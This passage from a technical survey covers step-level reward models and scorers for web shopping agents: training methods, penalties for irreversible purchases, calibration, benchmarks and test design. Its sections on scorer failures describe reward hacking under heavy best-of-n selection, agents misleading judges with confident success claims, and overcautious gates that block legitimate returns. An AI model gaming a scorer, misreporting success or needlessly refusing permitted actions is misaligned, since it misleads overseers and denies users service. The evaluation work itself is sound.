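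r = β × log [ π_PRM(a | history) / π_policy(a | history) ]

If the second model would select brass with probability 0.6 and the policy would select it with probability 0.4, the reward is about 0.02 when β is 0.05. OPRL standardises the rewards over all steps in the group, which puts them on the same scale as the outcome advantage, then adds them to that advantage. The formula resembles the progress advantage that Oh and colleagues calculated from a model before and after training, but OPRL trains the second model for this purpose.

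OPRL compares each step with a common mean, as the first version of DM-PRM did. It may be less likely to discourage buying, because the second model learns to prefer successful shopping attempts, all of which include a purchase. The researchers do not report average rewards by kind of action or how the episodes ended, so it is hard to tell whether this happens. When every attempt at a task fails, there is no successful attempt to pair with the failures, so the second model learns nothing from that task.

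The first version of the paper described the step rewards as potential-based shaping, which would have meant that they could not change which policy is best. The version published at ICLR, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), omits this claim and renames the method iStar. It shows only that the training objective corresponds to a model of preferences in which each attempt's score is the sum of its step rewards. The main WebShop results are the same in both versions.

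The table compares WebShop success rates from the three research groups. RLOO is an outcome-only algorithm, similar to GRPO, that compares each attempt with the average of the others.

| Source | Policy size | Outcome only | GiGPO | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 1.5B | 56.8% (GRPO) | 67.4% | Not tested |
| Feng and colleagues | 7B | 66.1% (GRPO) | 75.2% | Not tested |
| Fan, Zheng and colleagues | 1.5B | 59.1% (GRPO) | 66.1% | 72.2% (DM-PRM with GRPO) |
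| Liu and colleagues | 1.5B | 71.9% (RLOO) | 72.7% | 80.5% (OPRL) |
| Liu and colleagues | 7B | 77.4% (RLOO) | 84.1% | 86.5% (OPRL) |

Methods with step-level credit scored higher than those using outcomes alone in every row, but the table does not show which method is best. GiGPO with a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 75.2% in one paper and 84.1% in another. That 8.9-point gap is much larger than the 2.4 points between GiGPO and OPRL. Liu and colleagues report the best score from validation during training, which makes results look better than a test of the final policy would. Their 1.5B results come from a single run. No one has yet compared DM-PRM and OPRL in the same set-up.

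OPRL's success rate depends heavily on the weight of the step rewards. In single runs with the larger policy, success was 89.1% when step and outcome advantages had equal weight, 79.7% when the step advantage had half the weight, and 78.1% when it had double the weight. Training on outcomes alone gave 76.6%. Adding the step rewards to the final reward before calculating the advantage gave 81.3%.

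*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model's judgement of each step to the final outcome, then compares steps at the same position in different attempts, such as the fifth step of each. It also trains the judge alongside the policy. On ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms, success rose from 44.9% to 59.3% with a fixed judge and to 61.8% when the judge was trained too. The experiments did not include shopping, where comparing by position could match a purchase with a search and bring back the agent's reluctance to buy.

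### Penalising irreversible mistakes

The trained agents in DM-PRM's tests bought something in at least 92% of episodes. This is unsurprising, because WebShop resets after each purchase and a wrong order earns at least as much reward as an unfinished search.

VisualSokoban, a puzzle Liu and colleagues also used, is a better test of irreversible mistakes within an attempt. The agent pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a box in a corner may be stuck permanently. OPRL solved 91.7% of puzzles, compared with 86.3% for RLOO and 85.9% for GiGPO. The game has its own small step rewards and penalties. In a single run, these raised RLOO's success only from 85.9% to 87.5%, while OPRL reached 93.0%. The built-in rewards penalise extra moves and pushing a box off its target, but not pushing a box into a corner.

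For purchases, a developer can put the penalty for a wrong choice in the final reward. With the non-refundable lamp, the loss from a wrong purchase is 2.5 times the gain from a right one, so the rewards could be 1 for a right purchase, −2.5 for a wrong one and 0 for no purchase. These rewards give the same 71% threshold as before.

This can go wrong early in training, when most purchases are bad. Suppose eight attempts include one right purchase, five wrong ones and two that end without buying. The GRPO advantages are:

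| Result | Attempts | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right purchase | 1 | +2.65 | +1.74 |
| Wrong purchase | 5 | −0.38 | −0.76 |
| No purchase | 2 | −0.38 | +1.03 |

With the penalty, the two attempts that gave up receive more credit in total than the one that succeeded, so the agent may learn to stop buying before it learns to choose products well. A developer could start without the penalty and introduce it gradually as the purchases improve, although none of these experiments tested this.

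Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call the extreme form of this problem the inaction trap. When they trained agents with a penalty and no reward for success, the success rate fell to zero in every run, since doing nothing avoids every penalty. Their method keeps the outcome reward and adds a program that checks each action against fixed rules. The program penalizes forbidden actions and credits actions that meet a requirement, such as a check before a change.

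On TerminalBench, where agents work through a command line and can delete files or drop databases, the method reduced violations from 3.71 per episode under outcome-only training to 0.66. The number of useful actions rose from about 4 to 13. However, the agents completed only about 10% of tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, so the experiment does not show whether a competent agent would remain both careful and effective.

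Li and Shi give four rules for such penalties:

- Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a mere lack of progress.
- Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
- Reward the correct alternative as well as penalising the mistake.
- Make sure the agent sometimes finds that alternative early in training, if necessary by showing it examples, and that it cannot satisfy the check by a trick.

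A language model can judge an action when no program can check it. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a judge that compares whole trajectories, including tool calls, so an unsafe call can lower the reward even if the final answer looks acceptable. Because it judges whole trajectories, it is closer to an ORM than a PRM. It scores an unsafe call only after the call has happened, which can work in training because the call happens in a test environment.

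AI companies also train models to avoid destructive actions. OpenAI's system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex lists avoiding data destruction among the model's safety-training measures, and the card for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a section on the same risk. Training against deleting files is easier than training against buying the wrong product, because a program can recognise many destructive commands from their text.

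When a shopping agent is asked to buy a brass lamp, its "buy now" click looks the same whether the lamp it has chosen is brass or black. A rule could still reward the agent for opening the basket and the returns policy first, and penalise it for clicking "buy now" without doing so. This would teach the agent to check the order and returns policy before paying, but only the final reward's penalty for buying the wrong lamp would teach it to reject a black one after checking.

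## Testing a step scorer before it may spend money

Penalizing wrong purchases makes them rarer, but a developer still has to find out how many remain before giving the agent a customer's card. The test should show how often the scorer approves wrong payments and how often it blocks or delays correct ones.

### Why average step accuracy misleads

If a scorer judges 95% of steps correctly and its errors are independent, it judges all 20 steps of a shopping trip correctly only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. This makes the scorer look worse than it is, because the agent can correct most errors. If the scorer prefers the wrong product page, for example, the agent can go back. But if it wrongly approves payment for a non-refundable lamp, the agent can't undo the purchase, even if the other 19 judgements are correct.

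Errors are also rare, which inflates accuracy. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released CUAStepBench, which has human labels for 5,634 steps by agents in 177 applications. Only about 500 of the steps are errors, so a scorer that approved every step would be about 91% accurate.

A weak agent can also have a high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that the smallest of their five agents completed the fewest tasks but scored relatively well on this measure because it gave up early on hard tasks. They therefore also measured whether a scorer finds the first error in an attempt. The best of 20 models labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of attempts.

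Checking every step also causes more false alarms. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, calculates that a checker that wrongly stops 5% of good steps will interrupt 72% of 25-step tasks, but only 14% if it checks just three irreversible steps. In a test on 63 successful desktop runs, checking every step wrongly stopped all of them, while checking only the steps that change something stopped 24. A developer can therefore use a strict test for payments and a loose one, or none, for searches.

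### What to measure

No single number is enough, because a useless scorer can do well on any one of them.

| Measure | Calculation | How a useless scorer does well |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances at irreversible steps | Wrong payments approved / wrong payments proposed | Rejects every payment |
| Wrong purchases per completed task | Wrong purchases / tasks completed correctly | Approves only the easiest purchases |
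| Tasks abandoned | Trips without a purchase / trips where the right product was available | Approves every payment |
| Needless questions | Questions about right purchases / all trips | Never asks |
| Calibration error | Gap between scores and the share of purchases that are right | Gives every purchase the average success rate |

Abrich's results show why silent errors and correct completions should be measured together. In 52 runs of hospital administration tasks, added checks cut silent errors, where the system reports success but the result is wrong, from 61.5% to 1.9% of runs. But the share of runs completed correctly without help fell from 38.5% to 11.5%, because the system handed 45 runs to a person. The agent had done the task correctly in 17 of those 45. On 12 clinical tasks, silent errors fell to zero only because the system declined to approve anything.

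The comparison should include a rule that blocks nearly everything. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that blocks an action unless it can find a way to undo it. On simulated airline requests, the gate raised a small agent's average reward by 0.080, but a version that blocked almost every change raised it by 0.087. On retail requests, the gate cut a stronger agent's average reward from 0.455 to 0.213. It blocked that agent from processing returns 150 times and exchanges 103 times, although customers often have good reason to ask for both. Nobody had labelled the blocked actions, so the logs could not be used to count the mistaken blocks. A purchase test needs labels for the payments the scorer rejects as well as the ones it approves.

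### Building the test cases

The developer first lists the irreversible actions. *Benchmarking MLLM-based Web Understanding* (2025) classes a button as irreversible if no single step can reverse its effect, as with confirming a non-refundable payment. Under this rule, most returnable orders count too, since a return takes several steps.

Each test case should have a right and a wrong version that differ in one detail. For example, two baskets might differ only in the lamp (brass or black), the price (38 dollars or 43), or the return policy (free returns or none).

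*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how detection rates can mislead without such pairs. Its test set has 400 customer-service attempts, of which 100 are correct and 300 contain one inserted fault, such as a refund without an eligibility check. Four types of fault didn't change the final reply, so a judge that read only the request and the reply couldn't have detected them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the attempts with these faults, depending on the type, and it flagged the matching correct attempts just as often. When the same language model had to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct attempts. A smaller model detected 99% of faults, but it flagged 397 of the 400 attempts, so that rate doesn't show that it could tell faulty attempts from correct ones.

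Faults inserted for a test can be easier to catch than the ones an agent makes itself. The step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 inserted cases of an agent stopping too early. When a language model handled the requests itself, it stopped too early in 13 of 60 episodes, and the judge caught only 6 of those 13. The test set should therefore include wrong baskets that the developer's own agent prepared.

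The test should also include near misses. One example in *Beyond Binary* (2026) is clicking "Cart" when the instruction is "Buy". For a shopping agent, clicking "Buy" when the instruction is "Cart" is the more expensive mistake. *BabelJudge* (2026) gives other ways to corrupt a good attempt, such as changing a value in a command or removing a step.

The test must give the scorer only the information it would have before payment. *VisCritic* (2026) recommends comparing the screen before and after an action, which works for a reversible click but is too late to prevent a wrong order.

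### Calibration

A scorer is calibrated if the purchases it scores 0.9 are right nine times in ten. The buying threshold depends on this. To check it, a developer groups purchases by score and compares each group's average score with the share that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | average score in group b − share right in group b |

Here n_b is the number of purchases in group b and N is the total.

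A scorer with a low average calibration error can still make costly mistakes near the threshold. Suppose 800 purchases score 0.95 and 94% are right, while 200 score 0.75 and only half are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.058, which looks good. But 0.75 is above the 0.71 threshold for the non-refundable lamp, so the agent would make all 200 of those purchases and lose an average of 15 dollars on each. Scores just above the threshold therefore need a separate check.

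That check takes a fair amount of data. If 90 of 100 purchases in a group are right, the true share could be from about 82% to 95%. The result also depends on the mix of cases. Mohammadi reports an ECE of 0.033 for the step-checking judge but warns that the figure would not carry over to deployment, because three quarters of the test attempts were faulty.

### Two statistical traps

Testing a scorer on one candidate understates the risk of approving a wrong one when it will choose among many. If the scorer has a 5% chance of passing each wrong basket, its chance of passing at least one of five independent wrong baskets is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

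| Wrong candidates | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

The errors may not be independent. Five baskets with the same black lamp will probably all pass or all fail, which keeps the chance closer to 5%. The reliable way to measure that chance is to test with as many candidates as the agent will use.

False acceptances do more harm here than false rejections. They limit the success rate, to 87.1% for the earlier basket judge, while false rejections on their own only slow the search for a correct candidate. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves this for best-of-n. When a scorer makes both kinds of error, false rejections also lower the limit, but usually by less. Accepting every correct basket would raise the basket judge's limit only to 88.2%, while halving its false acceptances would raise it to 93.1%.

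An agent can make no wrong purchases in a test and still be unsafe. If its true rate of wrong purchases is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 clean trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. At a rate of 1%, an agent that makes a million purchases would make about 10,000 wrong ones.

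To show that the rate of wrong purchases is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 trials if none of them ends in a wrong purchase, 473 if one does, or 628 if two do. Repeating the same lamp purchase 300 times doesn't count as 300 independent trials.

The limit also depends on whether the developer counts trips or wrong baskets. If the agent proposed a wrong basket in only 30 of the 300 trips, the scorer had only 30 chances to accept one. Rejecting all 30 shows only that it accepts fewer than about 10% of wrong baskets. Testing the scorer on several hundred prepared wrong baskets is much quicker than waiting for the agent to produce that many.

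The same problem affects false alarms. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised none on 100 correct attempts, but its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% (this limit uses a slightly stricter convention than the 3/n rule). If 5% of real attempts were faulty, between 55% and 100% of its alarms would be justified.

### Current benchmarks

Several benchmarks besides WebRewardBench now test scorers on agents' steps. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents 984 pairs of commands, each with one right and one plausible but wrong, and the history that led to them. OS-Critic Bench is closest to a payment check because it labels actions the agent has proposed but not yet carried out. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a result on OS-Critic Bench.

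| Benchmark | What the scorer judges | Labelled cases | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench | Steps in finished attempts | 8,509 steps | 81.6% correct, by Gemini 3 Flash |
| ToolPRMBench | A right and a wrong command | 984 pairs | 78.6% correct, by a specially trained PRM |
| CUAStepBench | Steps in finished attempts | 5,634 steps | 43.0% of errors found, by SeekJudge |
| OS-Critic Bench | Proposed actions | 738 actions | F1 of 71.4%, with 1.9% false rejections |

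These scores come from models released by mid-2026, so newer ones may do better. None of the scores separates payments from harmless clicks.

On CUAStepBench, SeekJudge missed more than half of the errors, even though it reads the whole attempt before labelling any step. Fewer than half of the steps it flagged were errors. Wan and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, though, keeping tasks where their own judge's verdict on the outcome was uncertain.

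The top score on ToolPRMBench also needs to be read with care. The winning PRM trained on part of the data from two of the four sources. Its lead over GPT-5 comes entirely from one of those two, where it scored 86.4% and GPT-5 scored 44.1%, while GPT-5 did better on the other three sources. On the two sources the PRM had not trained on, it scored 84.7% and 73.3%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 91.5% and 93.0%.

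The critic tested on OS-Critic Bench uses a strict threshold for intervening, so it rarely interrupts a good action. This suits ordinary clicks, but a payment guard should usually block more payments, even if some are correct, so that fewer wrong ones go through.

AgentProcessBench also suggests that step and outcome judgements work well together. Fan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking choose among eight finished attempts at each research task. When the model chose by predicted outcome alone, its choice succeeded in 56.6% of tasks. This rose to 64.2% when it used step labels to choose among the attempts it expected to succeed. At least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 77.4% of tasks. For three of the five judges tested, step labels alone did worse than predicted outcomes alone.

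A judge that ranks high on a leaderboard may not be a good choice for a particular shop. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares 30 judges on 931 attempts. The judge that did best on five of its benchmarks was 90.6% accurate on AndroidWorld, 4.5 points below the best judge there.

### How scorers fail

Heavy selection, such as picking the top-scoring action from many candidates, is one common cause of failure. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under common conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets heavier. It may keep rising, or it may rise and then fall as the agent increasingly picks candidates that the scorer overrates. A developer can look for the turning point by testing with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates and counting the wrong purchases each time. The scores alone won't reveal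 it, because the winner's score keeps rising. *Whether or Where?* (2026) instead uses the calibration of the top-scoring candidates as a warning sign, which requires independently checking which ones are right.

The remedies help only partly. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robots chose among 75 candidate actions at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. In one setting this cut safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. For a purchase, it would sometimes mean buying a lower-scoring lamp, so using fewer candidates and a fixed threshold seems better. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that having several scorers vote reduces over-optimisation without eliminating it.

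A step scorer's scores can be meaningless in environments unlike those it was trained on. Web-Shepherd, which was trained on web pages, chose the right command in 49.2% of ToolPRMBench pairs, where guessing gives 50%. When scorers with less than 50% accuracy chose among eight candidates, the agent often did worse than it did without them. Oh and colleagues found a similar problem with ThinkPRM, a PRM trained on reasoning problems. On one agent's airline tasks, its 7-billion-parameter version scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one only 28% of the time.

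A scorer can also become too strict. On unfamiliar medical-records screens, Abrich's visual checker rejected 66 of 67 good actions. Scoring the first few harmless pages of each session, then rejecting only actions whose scores stood out from those, removed all the false rejections. The same method helped less on desktop tasks, where it cut false rejections from 38.1% to 17.5% but also reduced the share of failures caught from 35.1% to 26.3%.

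Shops may also deliberately mislead the agent. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tests web agents on six categories of manipulative design, which an agent can avoid if it notices them. The test shop in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) shows misleading pop-ups and adds items to the cart without any action by the agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) includes countdown timers and messages saying that only two items are left. These benchmarks test agents rather than scorers, so a developer has to add the scorer and check whether it prevents the bad purchases. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) has a useful design for this. It includes an honest and a misleading version of each page and keeps everything else the same.

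The agent can mislead the scorer. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), confident claims of success systematically mislead judges, whatever the actual result.

| Failure | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too much selection | Scores rise with more candidates, but the share of right purchases stalls or falls | Use fewer candidates and recalibrate on the purchases the agent selects |
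| Unfamiliar site | Rejections jump, or right and wrong baskets get similar scores | Ask about every purchase until there are enough local test cases to recalibrate |
| Misleading page | The scorer approves a basket on the misleading page but not on the honest one | Compare each item and the total with the user's request |
| Trust in the agent's claims | The score changes when only the agent's summary changes | Remove the summary and show the scorer the basket |
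| Excessive caution | Few wrong purchases, but many abandoned trips | Lower the threshold or ask the user |

Excessive caution may also come from the policy, if training has taught it to avoid purchases. Running the agent without the scorer shows whether the scorer or the policy is the cause.

### Testing on copies of a site

On a copy of a shop, the agent can buy thousands of wrong lamps at no cost. A sound test could go as follows:

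1. Fix the policy, the scorer, the number of candidates and the threshold. Changing any of them can change the error rates.
2. Set the threshold using one group of shops and products, and run the final test on another.
3. Run each instruction with the scorer, without it, and with a rule that asks the user about every payment.
4. Read the orders from the shop's database instead of relying on the agent's report.
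5. Have people review a sample of the results, including rejected baskets.

The last step matters because automatic checks make mistakes too. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which has expert labels for over 1,300 attempts at web tasks, shows that rule-based checks tend to reject many valid ones. Its experts also marked unintended side effects. A purchase test should record these too, because an agent may buy the right lamp but also sign the customer up for a subscription.

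The comparison with an agent that lacks the scorer has to be fair. Abrich first reported that after a simulated crash, unprotected agents created duplicate records in 10 of 16 episodes, while protected ones created none. But the unprotected agents could see only buttons and links, so they often couldn't tell that they had already saved a record. When Abrich repeated the test with page text visible to all agents, none of them created a duplicate in 32 episodes. In a test for duplicate orders, the unprotected agent should likewise be able to read the order history.

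A copy of a shop leaves out much of what happens in a real one. Its stock and prices usually don't change between approval and payment, and its sellers don't redesign their pages to attract shopping agents. Abrich also points to saves that go through late and to several workers handling the same job. Similarly, in a shop, a slow payment confirmation might lead the agent to order twice, or a family member might buy the same lamp from a shared account. A developer can add some of these events to the copy, but only the ones they think of.

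Next, the developer can run the agent in live shops and stop it just before payment, while people label the baskets. This tests the scorer on current pages, though it can't show what would have arrived. After that, the agent can buy a limited number of returnable goods, and the developer can compare each delivery with the request.

Once the agent is in regular use, people can't check every order, and a judge's count of wrong purchases will be too low if it misses many. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for deployed transaction agents, recommends correcting the count with a standard formula:

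true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 3% of all purchases, and a hand-checked sample shows that it flags 20% of wrong purchases and 1% of correct ones. The estimated share of purchases that are wrong is then (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.20 − 0.01), or about 10.5%, more than three times the flagged rate.
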